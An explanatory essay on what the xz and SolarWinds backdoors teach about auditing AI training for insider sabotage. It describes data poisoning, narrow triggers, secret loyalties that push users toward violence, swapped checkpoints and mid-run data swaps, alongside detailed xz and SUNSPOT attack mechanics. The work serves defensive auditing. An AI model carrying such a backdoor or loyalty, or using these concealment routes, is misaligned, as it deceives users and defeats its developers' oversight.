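# What three software backdoors teach about checking AI training for insider sabotage

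## How software is built, how models are trained, and where an insider can reach

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone deliberately plants in a computer system for their own benefit. Insiders, who have legitimate access, are well placed to plant one because they can alter the product while their colleagues are still making it. Software engineers have worried about this since the 1970s and have developed checks against it. AI developers face the same threat, but a model's behaviour comes from training rather than from code that a programmer wrote. Anyone checking a model for tampering will probably try the software checks first. How far those checks carry over depends on how closely making a model resembles making a program.

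### From source code to the user

A small program that compresses files starts as source code, the human-readable text its developers write. They keep it in a repository, a shared store that records each change with its date and author. Anyone who wants to change the program submits the altered lines. A maintainer, someone with the right to approve changes, reads them and accepts or rejects them.

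A processor cannot run source code, so a compiler, which is itself a program, translates it into a binary, the machine-readable form. In projects of any size, developers leave this to an automated process called the build, which runs on a machine called a build server. The server fetches the source code, adds the libraries of other people's code that the program depends on, runs the compiler and some tests, and packages the result.

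Most users receive the binary. Many open-source projects also publish a release archive (a "tarball"), a package of source files that others, such as Linux distributions, use to make their own builds. The archive may differ from the public repository, often for innocent reasons, and someone who reads only the repository will not see the difference. Finally, the publisher signs the package. A digital signature lets the recipient check that the file came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has altered it since. The signature is valid even if the file was already bad when the publisher signed it.

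What users run can therefore differ from what reviewers read. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification, distinguishes source integrity from build integrity. Source integrity means that the source code reflects what the producer intended and went through the expected review. Build integrity means that the package was built from that source code, following the producer's own build instructions. The two main tools for build integrity are provenance records and reproducible builds. A provenance record is a signed or tamper-resistant account of what went into an artefact and who made and approved it. A reproducible build gives a bit-for-bit identical binary whenever the inputs are the same. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) explains that an outside party can then recompile the program and compare hashes (short fingerprints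 computed from a file), and that a mismatch reveals tampering.

### From collected text to a deployed model

A training pipeline is the data, code, machines and people that produce a trained model. Most developers of large models keep theirs private, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, published nearly all of its pipeline for a language model in *Olmo 3* (2025), which makes that model a convenient example.

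A language model takes in text and calculates which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next. The calculation depends on billions of numbers called weights, which start out more or less random. During training, a program gives the model a piece of text, measures the error in its prediction, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The program repeats this an enormous number of times.

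The first stage, pre-training, uses a vast amount of text. Olmo 3's developers cleaned 9 trillion tokens and selected a mix of 6 trillion from them. At three words for every four tokens and 250 words a minute, one person reading nonstop would need more than 30,000 years to read that mix. The developers then trained the model in two shorter stages on more specialised material, to strengthen skills such as mathematics and coding and to accustom it to long documents.

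The pretrained model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Post-training shapes its behaviour through a series of smaller training rounds. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample answers. In preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. In reinforcement learning, it learns from the scores that a person, a program or another model gives its own answers. After each stage, the developers can save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's weights. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses such checkpoints to study what post-training changes inside a model. The smaller Olmo 3 model it studies has two main lines of post-training from the same base model, one for explicit reasoning and one for conversation.

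Before deployment, the developer often shrinks the model by rounding its weights to a lower precision, which is called quantisation. This produces a new file with different numbers, usually under the old name. Serving software then loads the file and passes users' requests to the model.

### Where the comparison holds, and where it breaks

Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, compared training to compiling in his November 2017 essay *Software 2.0*. He described the dataset and the rough design of the network as source code, which training compiles into a binary, the finished network. Security engineers at Google later put the comparison to practical use in *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), which treats a training run as a build, the data and training code as its sources and dependencies, and the model as the resulting package.

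| Software | AI model | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Training data, training code and settings | Code gives instructions; data mostly give examples |
| Compiler and libraries | Training frameworks, earlier models, outside datasets | Some of the tools are themselves trained models |
| Build on a build server | Training run on a cluster of machines | A large run costs far more and does not repeat exactly |
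| Binary | Weights | Engineers can take a binary apart; weights mostly resist this |
| Signed release | Deployed checkpoint | A signature covers the file and leaves its training open |

The comparison fails where it would be most useful, because nobody writes down the model's behaviour. If the compression program deletes a user's files, a reviewer can look for the line of source code that orders the deletion. If the line exists, the reviewer can ask who wrote it. If it doesn't, something went wrong between source and binary. Either result narrows the search. When a model gives a harmful answer, there is no such line to find. The training code may be correct, since it only describes how to adjust weights, and the data may contain nothing that reads like an instruction to do harm.

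Cesarano and Monperrus describe this as the difference between symbolic artefacts, whose behaviour an engineer can work out by inspecting them, and trained artefacts, whose behaviour inspection alone does not reveal. Chaudhuri and colleagues similarly argue that an analyst can feasibly reverse-engineer a conventional binary, while observers of a model see only how it responds to a small fraction of possible inputs. Researchers can now read some features out of weights, so Google (2025) somewhat overstated the problem when its security blog called models "an uninspectable collection of weights". But researchers cannot yet translate a whole model back into something like source code.

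Some AI developers publish long documents on how their models should behave, which guide the people who write training examples and the models that grade answers. But no compiler turns these documents into weights, and a model may depart from them simply because training worked imperfectly. Such departures are common and, on their own, are weak evidence of sabotage, whereas a mismatch between source code and binary in a reproducible build is a strong sign that something is wrong with the build.

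### Backdoors, triggers and secret loyalties

The usual way to plant a backdoor in a model is to poison its training data with examples meant to produce a behaviour the developer does not intend. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could generally write sound code but have a backdoor that makes it add subtle security flaws when clues in the files suggest it is working for the United States government.

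A backdoor's trigger is the input or circumstance that activates it. In a blog post on the same subject, Banerjee gives the simple example of a model that writes insecure code whenever it reads the text "var_47". He also notes that attackers face a trade-off between causing widespread damage and avoiding detection. A trigger as broad as "any American codebase" would do widespread damage, but the developer's own testers would quite plausibly activate it before release. Hardly anyone would stumble on "var_47", but the backdoor would then affect only files that contain that text. An attacker who already has access to a target's files could add it to them. Software backdoors can have triggers too. The one in the compression tool xz was triggered by a cryptographic key that the attacker controlled.

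A secret loyalty is a model's hidden disposition to advance a particular party's interests, with or without a trigger. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained small models to serve one politician. When a user expressed extreme views and acting on them would benefit this politician, the model encouraged the user to act, even violently. With other users, or with a different politician, it was supposed to behave as a normal assistant. Lamerton and Roger distinguish this from a standard backdoor, which ties a fixed trigger to a fixed response. With a secret loyalty, the attacker need not choose the response in advance, because the behaviour is defined by whom it benefits. Banerjee and Aarne use the term for something more ambitious, a model that schemes on its attacker's behalf across many situations and needs no trigger. The two usages seem to differ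 in degree, and the more ambitious kind is harder to audit because there is less of a fixed pattern to look for.

### Three positions of trust

The maintainer who approves changes decides what counts as legitimate source code. CNCF's *Malicious maintainer introduces sophisticated backdoor in xz* reports that an attacker or group of attackers spent several years earning that position, then used it to insert a backdoor. An AI developer divides the corresponding power among the people who select datasets, approve training code and choose settings. A code maintainer leaves a list of changes, but Chaudhuri and colleagues note that version control is less mature for datasets, so cleaning, copying or extending a dataset can change its contents without anyone recording a new version.

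Someone who controls the build machine can insert malicious code without touching the source code. At the software company SolarWinds, attackers placed a program on the build platform that did this during each build. In AI, the people in the corresponding position run the training cluster and look after the stored checkpoints. They can interfere in one way that someone on a build server can't, because many training libraries allow an operator to feed new data or code into a run already under way. Someone with access to the deployment machines could also train a bad model elsewhere and replace the legitimate weights with its weights. Even a thorough review of the training data would miss this attack. Banerjee and Aarne single it out as a concern and recommend signed checkpoints and checksums as the defence.

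An insider who makes the tools works further from the finished product but can still tamper with it. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed with a compiler he built in 1975 that a tool can insert a backdoor into programs whose source code is clean. Cesarano and Monperrus measured a typical set of 48 open-source projects for building and running AI systems and found that it pulls in 11,508 packages, with about 392 million lines of code in total. They also report that early in 2026 attackers used a compromised dependency to publish a backdoored release of one such project, LiteLLM, and that the release stole users' cloud credentials. The attack did not alter any model, but it too came through the tools. Earlier models are also tools when they write or grade the examples a new model learns from.

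An outsider can try to poison a model by putting text on the public web and hoping that a developer collects it for pre-training, but cannot control whether the text survives filtering. Post-training data come mostly from private sources, so poisoning them generally takes inside access, which also lets the attacker study the filters beforehand. Banerjee and Aarne worry about junior researchers, who handle data and weights directly, and about executives, who can often override security controls and explain away unusual access. Software safeguards offer little protection against malicious leaders. SLSA can reduce the risk from insiders within a trusted organisation, but it expressly excludes organisations that produce malicious software on purpose.

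The SolarWinds attackers were outsiders who broke in and gained an insider's access. The case is still relevant to insider sabotage because a build machine produces the same tampered binary whoever controls it, and comparing the binary with its source code would work equally well against an employee. The parallel is weaker for detecting the attacker, because an intruder may leave traces of breaking in and keeping access, such as an odd login, while an employee with a valid account may not.

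Two intervals are worth measuring in each of these cases. Preparation time runs from the attacker's first known step to the first release of tampered software or a tampered model. Time in circulation runs from that release to the discovery of the tampering. Colleagues have more chances to notice something when preparation takes longer, and users suffer more harm the longer the tampered release circulates.

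### What an auditor has to ask

An auditor who suspects tampering can start by asking whether people can read the inputs. People write source code for other people to read, although an attacker may hide things in parts that reviewers skip. People can also read individual training examples, but there are far too many for people to review, and a planted example need not look harmful.

If reading fails, another possible check is to repeat the process and compare the results. A reproducible build makes this almost mechanical, since anyone can rebuild the software from the same source and compare hashes. In training, however, small rounding differences, which depend on the order in which processors add numbers, build up over millions of steps. Two honest runs of the same procedure therefore end with different weights, so mismatched hashes don't show that either run was tampered with.

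Testers looking for hidden behavior in a finished model have one advantage over those examining a binary. They can question the model in ordinary language, millions of times if necessary. But they still have to hit on the trigger, or on a situation in which a secret loyalty shows.

An auditor also needs to know whether the tools can be trusted. A known check for compilers is diverse double-compiling, in which the auditor rebuilds the compiler through a second, independent compiler and compares the results. This works because the two results should be identical, which can't be expected of two training runs.

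## The xz backdoor: a maintainer hides code in test files

xz Utils is a set of open-source tools for compressing files. Many Linux programs, including some that install other software, rely on its library, liblzma. In February 2024 one of the project's two maintainers published a release with a backdoor in it, which let the holder of a secret key run commands on other people's servers. The source code was public and the build was reproducible, so an auditor could in principle both read the inputs and repeat the process. Neither check exposed the backdoor. An engineer found it about five weeks later, because logins had become half a second slower.

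### Two years of useful work

Lasse Collin designed the .xz file format between 2005 and 2008 with help from others, and in 2021 he still maintained the software as an unpaid hobby. On 29 October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan, presumably a pseudonym, sent a first patch to the project's mailing list, adding a settings file for text editors. A second patch, a month later, appeared to fix a problem with reproducible builds. The programmer Russ Cox, who reconstructed the events in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), found nothing wrong with these patches or the others that soon followed.

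In April 2022 an account in the name of Jigar Kumar complained on the list that Jia Tan's patches took too long to land, although Collin had already merged four of them. In May a "Dennis Ens" asked whether anyone still maintained the project's Java version. Collin apologised for his slowness and said that Jia Tan had been helping him off the list and might take on a bigger role. The emails became harsher in June, when Kumar wrote that nothing would progress until there was a new maintainer. Collin answered that long-term mental health issues had limited what he could do. Ens offered sympathy and, in the same message, suggested that Collin hand the project over. By 29 June Collin was describing Jia Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already".

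The journalist Brian Krebs noted that many of these email addresses never appeared anywhere else on the internet, even in data breaches. Cox thinks the attacker probably invented them to push Collin into giving up control, and that it worked. The pressure may have mattered slightly less than Cox thinks, because Collin first raised the idea of a bigger role for the attacker on 19 May, before the worst of the emails. By then, months of competent free help had probably done much to persuade him.

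Jia Tan joined the project's GitHub organisation in October 2022. On 30 December they merged a batch of changes straight into the repository, which shows that they had commit access (the right to change the repository without asking anyone) by then. Accounts of their first release differ. Cox writes that Jia Tan tagged and built version 5.4.2 on 18 March 2023. Collin, who later reviewed the project's history commit by commit on its website, Tukaani, writes that he made and signed the release archive himself and that Jia Tan signed only the tag, the label that marks one state of the repository as the release. Jia Tan took over making the archives with version 5.4.3, and a later archive contained part of the attack.

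Most of Jia Tan's contributions were real work. Colomar (2024), in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, counted 690 commits under the name, some copies of the same change on different branches. In his review, Collin approves nearly all the commits he covers, often after small repairs, and dates the first commit that prepared the backdoor to January 2024. According to his statement on the incident, Tukaani's *xz backdoor* (2024), purging the malicious files from the repository would have required dropping eight commits.

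This record earned trust outside the project too. OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service, tests open-source programs with automatically generated inputs to find faults. Jia Tan became its main contact for xz in March 2023. In June an account called Hans Jansen, with no other presence on the internet, supplied patches that made xz use indirect functions, or "ifuncs", which let a library choose between several versions of a function while a program is starting up. In July Jia Tan asked OSS-Fuzz to test xz with ifuncs switched off, citing a technical incompatibility. *On the critical path to implant backdoors and the effectiveness of potential mitigation techniques* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) reports that a bot labelled the request ready to merge because Jia Tan was a listed contact with a history of contributions, and that OSS-Fuzz accepted it quickly. The request may have been innocent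 in itself, but the backdoor later entered through the ifuncs.

### From test file to login server

The attacker needed to get machine code into liblzma without putting it where a reviewer would read it. On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan added several files to the project's folder of test data. Developers need such files, including deliberately damaged ones, to check how a compression library handles them. According to the folder's README, which predated Jia Tan's involvement, many of the files were made by hand, byte by byte, and had no better source code than the files themselves. Two of the files Jia Tan added, one supposedly corrupt and one supposedly good, contained scrambled scripts and the backdoor's machine code.

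These files did nothing until an altered build script unpacked them. Jia Tan put that script only in the release archive for version 5.6.0, published the next day. Like much Unix software, xz uses a tool called Autoconf to generate a long configuration script, which inspects the user's machine and then writes the instructions for the compiler. Developers usually leave the generated script and its helper files out of the repository and add them when they pack the archive, so an extra helper file there was not unusual. Jia Tan's file was a modified copy of a standard helper, build-to-host.m4, with a higher version number, a current copyright date and some extra lines. Cox analyzes it in *The xz attack shell script* (2024) and judges the changes fairly plausible at first sight.

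During configuration, the extra lines searched the source folders for the "corrupt" test file, undid a simple swap of characters, decompressed the result and ran it as a script. That script extracted a second, much longer script from the other test file. The second script changed the compiler's instructions so that the build would link the backdoor into liblzma. It scattered its new lines so nobody would see them side by side.

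First, though, it checked a list of conditions and stopped if any failed. The machine had to run Linux on an x86-64 processor, with the GNU compiler and linker, and the build had to be producing a Debian or RPM package (the formats used by Debian, Fedora and related distributions). Someone who compiled the archive by hand would therefore have got a clean library. Andres Freund, who discovered the backdoor and reported it in the email *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), suspected that the attacker added the packaging condition to hinder investigators.

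The backdoor targeted sshd, the OpenSSH server program that administrators use to log in to machines remotely. OpenSSH itself does not use liblzma, but Debian, Fedora and several other distributions modify sshd so that it can notify systemd, the software that starts and supervises services. Systemd's library depended on liblzma, so starting sshd on those systems also loaded liblzma. The ifunc mechanism then ran the backdoor's code before sshd began its own work.

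A program keeps a table of addresses for the functions it uses from libraries, and Linux commonly locks this table early in start-up for safety. The backdoor ran before the lock, so it could change the entry for RSA_public_decrypt, which sshd calls when it verifies a login key, to point to its own code. Ordinary logins still worked, apparently because the backdoor passed them on to the normal routines. When a certificate came from the holder of the attacker's private key, the backdoor ran a command contained in the certificate without completing the login. In April 2024, Lins and colleagues had no evidence that the attacker had ever used the backdoor.

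### What a reader of the repository would have seen

Someone who read the public repository in March 2024 would have found the two test files but not build-to-host.m4, the script that unpacked them. The repository also held no useful trace of the script. Lins and colleagues count an entry telling the version-control system to ignore build-to-host.m4 among the attacker's preparations, but Collin's review calls that entry correct, because the build tools generate the file along with several similar ones. Collin seems more reliable on this point because he wrote the project's rules.

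The test files offered slightly more evidence. Otto Kekalainen, a Debian developer, audited the package in *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected with better Git and Debian packaging practices?* (2025). He notes that Jia Tan added the files without test code or an explanation, and pushed the commit directly, without a review. He thinks this looked like ordinary sloppiness, and that only another xz developer could have seen how far it fell short of the project's habits. According to Collin's notes, the project's test script tries to decompress every file in the folder, so the planted files would have been tested like any others. This contradicts Freund's claim that no test in 5.6.0 used the files, which would have been a stronger clue.

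Jia Tan also planted one piece of sabotage in readable text, a stray full stop at the start of a line in a build file. It broke the check for Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts what a program may do, so the check would always report Landlock as unavailable in builds that used this file. Cox could not tell what the sabotage was for. The repository lists Collin as the change's committer, and Cox thinks he probably overlooked the typo.

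For someone checking a training pipeline, the test files are the more worrying precedent. In one folder of xz, reviewers accepted files they could not read, based on a description of their purpose. Developers of large models accept most of their training data in much the same way. A saboteur who plants training examples also does not need an altered build script to unpack them, because the model already learns from every example it receives in an ordinary training run.

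### Five weeks in circulation

Jia Tan released version 5.6.0 on 24 February 2024, after 848 days of preparation. Debian added it to its unstable branch two days later, and by 27 February Jia Tan was emailing a Fedora developer to get it into the next Fedora release.

On 29 February a developer proposed that systemd's library should stop loading liblzma. The proposal was part of a general effort to trim systemd's dependencies and had nothing to do with the backdoor, but it would have cut the path from liblzma to sshd, disabling the backdoor without revealing it. The systemd project accepted the proposal on 5 March. The attacker then had to get the backdoor into stable distributions before the new systemd arrived there. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont has speculated that the attacker knew of the plan and hurried because of it. That is possible, as the systemd developers had mentioned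 the idea in late January.

On 4 March Red Hat's distributions began to show errors from Valgrind, a tool that detects mistakes in how programs use memory. The errors pointed to the function through which the backdoor entered, and arose because the backdoor relied on a memory layout that some builds did not have. On 8 March Jia Tan committed a supposed fix, which Cox's timeline describes as an effective misdirection. The real fix came a day later, in new versions of the two test files. Jia Tan said that the original files contained random data generated on their own machine, and that they had regenerated the files from a constant seed so that others could reproduce them. Version 5.6.1, released the same day, also added a way to load further scripts from new test files, so the attacker would not have needed another excuse to replace old ones.

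Freund, a PostgreSQL developer who works at Microsoft, was using Debian's unstable branch. Over several weeks he noticed that SSH logins took a lot of processor time, and he too saw Valgrind errors. He timed a login under a nonexistent user name. The server took 0.299 seconds to refuse it before the backdoored library was in place and 0.807 seconds afterwards. Most of the extra time apparently went on searching the running program's memory for the functions that the backdoor was designed to replace.

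Freund had trouble finding the cause because the delay disappeared when he started sshd from an ordinary terminal or with certain debugging settings. He recorded the processor's path through the program with the backdoor active and inactive, and looked for where the two paths diverged. He first suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's package, but then found the altered script in the project's own archives. Since a maintainer seemed to be involved, he did not report it to the project. He alerted Debian and a private mailing list for distributions on 28 March, and told the public on 29 March. Kekalainen believes that without the half-second delay the backdoor would most likely have survived for months or years.

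By then it had been in circulation for 33 days. It had reached Fedora's development and beta versions and Debian's unstable and testing branches, but few stable systems. Removing it was still awkward because package managers treat a higher version number as newer and resist downgrades, so Debian named its replacement "5.6.1+really5.4.5-1". CNCF reports that other ecosystems had to override their version ordering. GitHub also disabled the xz repository for some days, which made it harder for outsiders to study the attack.

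Copies of the malicious files were still available after the clean-up. Collin and others decided not to rewrite the repository's history, so it still contains the two test files, which are harmless without the script, although antivirus programs flag them. The archives are no longer on GitHub or the project's website. But a year after the discovery, Julien Malka, a developer of the Linux distribution NixOS, could still download the backdoored archive from the NixOS cache, and he used it for an experiment.

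### Who was Jia Tan?

Freund thought it more likely that the maintainer was involved than that an intruder had taken over the maintainer's computer, because Jia Tan had discussed the false "fixes" on several mailing lists over several weeks. That makes xz a case of insider sabotage in the strict sense, even if the insider had sought the position in order to abuse it. Lins and colleagues speculate that a sophisticated organisation with stable funding was behind the attack, because it was long and complex.

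Attempts to work out who was behind Jia Tan have rested on thin evidence. Each commit records a time zone, and Colomar found that 676 of Jia Tan's 690 commits used the one that covers China and several neighbouring countries. The other 14 used zones that matched Israel's summer and winter time. He guessed that Jia Tan lived in China and worked for Israel. He also thought that two unusually large commits on 12 February 2024 were probably the start of the final push.

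Joey Hess, another developer, objected that Collin had made many of the 14 commits on Jia Tan's behalf. His objection is preserved in a reply by Nossum (2024), in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*. Collin's review confirms this for the two large commits, which he had requested, edited and committed in Jia Tan's name by agreement. The history that Kekalainen printed for his audit also contains a change by Collin with the same timestamp, to the second. So the time zone on those two commits most likely came from Collin's computer. Four commits from late February and early March 2024 are harder to explain this way because Jia Tan is also listed as the committer, though Collin mentions settings that can copy one date over another. In any case, anyone can set a computer to any time zone.

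### Would reproducible builds have caught it?

Malka (2025) argues that NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor. A year earlier, Lins and colleagues wrote that a reproducible build doesn't help if it starts from a compromised archive. Both claims are right because they refer to different comparisons.

The usual reproducibility check is a rebuild from the same inputs, which for xz meant the release archive, including the altered script. Anyone who rebuilt an affected package under the same conditions would have reproduced the backdoor, and the matching hashes would have been falsely reassuring. Malka rebuilt the core packages from 17 past states of the NixOS package collection, from 2017 to 2023, and got a bit-for-bit identical xz every time.

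Comparing the archive with the repository is an obvious remedy, and *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* (2025) lists poor auditing of the differences among the factors that enabled the attack. But many of the differences are legitimate. In the clean version 5.8.1, Kekalainen found that the archive adds a configuration script of 26,434 lines, a change log of 17,392 lines, and dozens of smaller files, including a harmless build-to-host.m4. In 5.6.0, the comparison would have listed the malicious copy of that file as one more new file. The repository had no version of it, so the altered lines would not have stood out. To find them, a reviewer would have needed to fetch the standard copy and compare the two. Kekalainen concludes that a diligent Debian packager could not reasonably have spotted the attack. The one clue he concedes is the file's serial number, which was 30, while copies in other packages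 had numbers such as 3 or 5.

The project had already made a more promising comparison before releasing 5.4.5. Collin noticed that the file permissions and ownership details were wrong in the archive Jia Tan had prepared. He generated his own archive, compared the contents, found no other difference and let the release go ahead. Comparing two generated archives removes most of the harmless differences, because the legitimate extra files appear in both. The same check on 5.6.0 would have shown the altered script to Collin, the person best able to recognise it. PostgreSQL has made its archives reproducible, so anyone can generate one from the repository and check it against the released version, which it should match exactly. Each project has to make its own archives reproducible, however, and Malka expects adoption to be slow.

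Distributions could also build straight from the repository instead of using the archives that maintainers make, as Arch Linux began to do for xz on the day the backdoor was discovered. This was uncommon at the time. Lins and colleagues looked at roughly 61 Debian packages that popular server software depends on. Only 10 used the archive that the hosting platform generates automatically from the repository, and for 9 the researchers could not establish exactly where the code came from.

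Malka's own proposal allows the archive to differ from the repository as long as the differences don't change the compiled program. The distribution builds the program twice, once from each source, and compares the binaries. Extra manuals and change logs don't affect the library, so they don't show up in the comparison. NixOS had a particular reason to want this check, because it needs xz to unpack other software before it has the tools to build xz from the repository. It therefore has to start from the maintainer's archive and can only check it afterwards.

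Malka tried the method on the backdoored 5.6.1, and the two libraries came out identical. NixOS does not build RPM or Debian packages, so the script did not install the backdoor. The results differed only after he set a variable that made the build look like an RPM build. The library built from the archive was then 258 kilobytes, and the one built from the repository was 210. The experiment supports a narrower claim than his title, which he admits in a footnote is "a little bit catchy". If Debian or Fedora had run this comparison within their normal package builds, where the script's conditions held, they would very probably have noticed the difference before release. Anywhere else, the comparison would have been falsely reassuring because the backdoor would not have been installed, just as testing a backdoored model without its trigger is falsely reassuring because the bad behavior does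 not appear.

Once people knew about the attack, matching binaries helped assess whether Arch's package contained the backdoor. In a message to a security mailing list, Patrakov (2024) compared the library from Arch's supposedly infected package with the one from its replacement and found the same machine code in both. Either both contained the backdoor or neither did, and since the script skipped builds like Arch's, he tentatively concluded that neither did. He thanked the reproducible-builds project for making the analysis easy.

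Other defences target the mechanism itself. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) describes a sandbox that separates the phases of a build, and reports that this stops the xz build from linking the backdoor into the library. In *Not In My Git Yard*, Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026) present Lily, a tool that feeds large numbers of generated inputs to a new version of a program. It flags any input that makes the program call on the operating system in a way that is unusual for the new version and absent from the old one. In ten-minute trials, it detected on average 90% of backdoored commits and 83% of backdoored releases, with false alarms on 0.2% of safe commits and 4.3% of safe releases. They conclude that Lily would probably have stopped three real attacks, on PHP, vsFTPd and ProFTPD. The three do not include xz, whose backdoor activated only inside sshd and ran commands only for the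 holder of one key, so random inputs to xz alone would have had little chance of triggering it.

The comparisons between archive and repository would have exposed the attack only because Jia Tan kept the altered script out of the repository. If Jia Tan had committed it alongside the test files, the archive and the repository would have matched, and so would the two binaries. Jia Tan presumably thought that too risky, because a stranger might have read the script. If so, public review did constrain the attack, although nobody reading the repository caught it.

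## SolarWinds: source code swapped during the build

SolarWinds sells software for managing computer networks. Companies and government agencies use its main product, Orion, to monitor their servers. Between March and June 2020, SolarWinds released Orion updates that contained a backdoor, now known as SUNBURST. Intruders had put a program called SUNSPOT on the server that built Orion. During each build, SUNSPOT swapped one source file for a backdoored copy and restored the original afterwards. No SolarWinds developer had written the backdoor, and it was not in the company's source code repository.

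The intruders were outsiders who had taken over insiders' access. The US government attributed the attack to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service in April 2021 (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Court Dismisses Most of SEC’s Claims Against SolarWinds*, 2024). An employee in charge of the build server could have installed the same program much more easily.

### One build, step by step

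*SUNSPOT*, an analysis that the security company CrowdStrike published in January 2021 while helping SolarWinds investigate, describes how the program worked. The program's file name resembled that of an ordinary Windows component, and a scheduled task started it whenever the server booted. It first gave itself the privileges of a debugger, a tool for inspecting running programs, so that it could read other processes' memory.

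It then searched the running processes every second for MsBuild.exe, the Microsoft tool that runs compilations. Because it checked so often, it could replace a source file before the compiler read it.

MsBuild can compile any product, so SUNSPOT checked whether the build was for Orion. It read MsBuild's command line (the instruction that had started MsBuild) from memory and looked for the Orion project's folder. If it didn't find that folder, it did not change the build. SolarWinds reported in May 2021 that it had not found the backdoor in any of its more than 70 other products.

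The copy of SUNSPOT that CrowdStrike analysed targeted a single file, InventoryManager.cs. SUNSPOT computed the file's hash and replaced the file only if the hash matched the version for which the attackers had prepared their replacement. It stored the replacement in encrypted form and checked its hash too, in case the decryption had gone wrong. An incompatible or garbled file could have broken the build, and the developers would have looked for the cause. But the first check also made the attack more fragile, because any edit to that file by a SolarWinds developer would have stopped SUNSPOT from inserting the backdoor until the attackers supplied a new replacement.

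When both hashes matched, SUNSPOT saved the original under another name and moved the backdoored copy into its place. MsBuild then compiled it along with the rest of Orion. The backdoored copy added a few lines to an existing function to start the backdoor in the background. If the backdoor failed to start, those lines discarded the error so that Orion would not crash.

Compilers print warnings about code that is legal but looks suspicious. The attackers surrounded their edits with instructions that switched these warnings off and then on again. Otherwise, an unfamiliar warning in the build log might have led a SolarWinds developer to the attackers' code.

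SUNSPOT waited for MsBuild to finish, then restored the original file and deleted the backup. The attackers apparently also planned how to shut it down. Killing it halfway through a swap might have left a half-altered source file, and a failed build would have drawn attention, so SUNSPOT responded to a stop signal by completing any swap in progress before quitting.

### Why review, logs and signature all passed

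Code review covers the source code repository, which the attackers never changed. In its filing of 14 December 2020, which appears in Board Cybersecurity's *2020-12-14 SolarWinds Corp Cybersecurity Incident* (2020), SolarWinds traced the backdoor to the build system and said that the repository did not contain it. A reviewer could therefore have read all of Orion's source code there without finding the backdoor. Even someone who opened InventoryManager.cs on the build server would have seen the original file, unless a build was running.

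The build log recorded a normal build, since the compilation succeeded and printed no new warnings. SUNSPOT kept its own log with the date and time of each swap, but it encrypted the entries and named the file to look like a log from VMware, a common brand of server software.

Zero Day's *Research Uncovers New Command Servers Used in SolarWinds Campaign* reports that the automated system compiled Orion and then signed it with an authentic SolarWinds certificate. The backdoor was already in the binary when it was signed, so customers who checked the signature had no warning.

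A provenance record from the same server would probably have passed as well, because it would have correctly named the repository, version and build instructions. To catch the swap, someone would have had to record a hash of each source file as the compiler read it, using a system the attackers did not control.

A training pipeline can have the same gap. Someone who runs the cluster could swap a data file while the training run is reading it and restore the original afterwards. An auditor who later read the whole stored dataset would not see the swapped-in data that the model had learned from.

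### From first access to disclosure

As SolarWinds investigated, it moved its estimate of when the intrusion began to an earlier date. Its *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, posted on 11 January 2021, dates the earliest suspicious activity to September 2019. Cybersecurity Dive's report on the company's timeline puts the first access on 4 September and the first known test on 12 September. By May 2021 SolarWinds had found evidence that the intruders had been in its systems for at least nine months before a trial run in October 2019, so since about January 2019 or earlier. It could not tell how they had got in. It thought the most likely explanations were an unknown flaw in another company's product, password guessing, or a deception such as a phishing email.

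The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gave a more specific account when it sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, for misleading investors. The SEC's *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that the intruders entered through the company's virtual private network in January 2019, using stolen credentials and a device that SolarWinds did not manage. A network engineer had warned in 2018 that such a device "can basically do whatever without us detecting it until it's too late". A court dismissed most of the SEC's claims in July 2024. The SEC dropped the rest with prejudice on 20 November 2025, meaning it cannot bring them again, according to its *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025). No trial tested the allegations, but the complaint is still useful because it quotes many internal messages from 2020, although the SEC chose which ones.

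Sources also differ on the date of the trial run. SolarWinds places it in October 2019, and the SEC places it in November. TechTarget's *SolarWinds confirms supply chain attack began in 2019* reports that the attackers kept injecting test code through November, so both dates may belong to the same series of tests. The test code was harmless, and Krebs on Security (2021) reports that it went out to customers in an October update. Nobody noticed the code, and a developer who did would have found nothing malicious in it, so the attackers could test SolarWinds' checks at fairly low risk. A company can run the same test on itself by having someone slip a harmless change into a build and seeing whether anyone notices.

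CrowdStrike dates SUNSPOT to 11:40 on 20 February 2020, based on a timestamp in the file. An attacker can forge a timestamp, but SolarWinds also says the real injections began that day.

| Date | Event | First-hand source |
|---|---|---|
| About January 2019 | Intruders have access to SolarWinds' systems | SolarWinds; the SEC alleges the same month |
| October 2019 | SolarWinds releases a version of Orion with harmless test code in it | SolarWinds |
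| 20 February 2020 | Attackers compile SUNSPOT | CrowdStrike |
| March to June 2020 | SolarWinds releases backdoored updates | SolarWinds' filing, in Board Cybersecurity |
| June 2020 | Attackers remove the backdoor code from SolarWinds' environment | SolarWinds |
| 12 December 2020 | SolarWinds learns of the backdoor | SolarWinds |
| 14 December 2020 | SolarWinds discloses the attack to investors | SolarWinds' filing, in Board Cybersecurity |

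Preparation took about fourteen months, and the backdoor was in circulation for about nine. If the harmless October release counts as the first tampered one, preparation took about nine months and tampered releases were in circulation for about fourteen.

The attackers cleaned up in June 2020 but left a copy of SUNSPOT on disk, which CrowdStrike later analysed. The SEC alleges that they were still using the private network until about November. It also alleges that between December 2019 and December 2020 they took about seven million emails from more than 70 employees, some of whom worked in security. They may well have been able to read what SolarWinds' staff wrote about Orion's odd behaviour.

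### 18,000 downloads, about 100 victims

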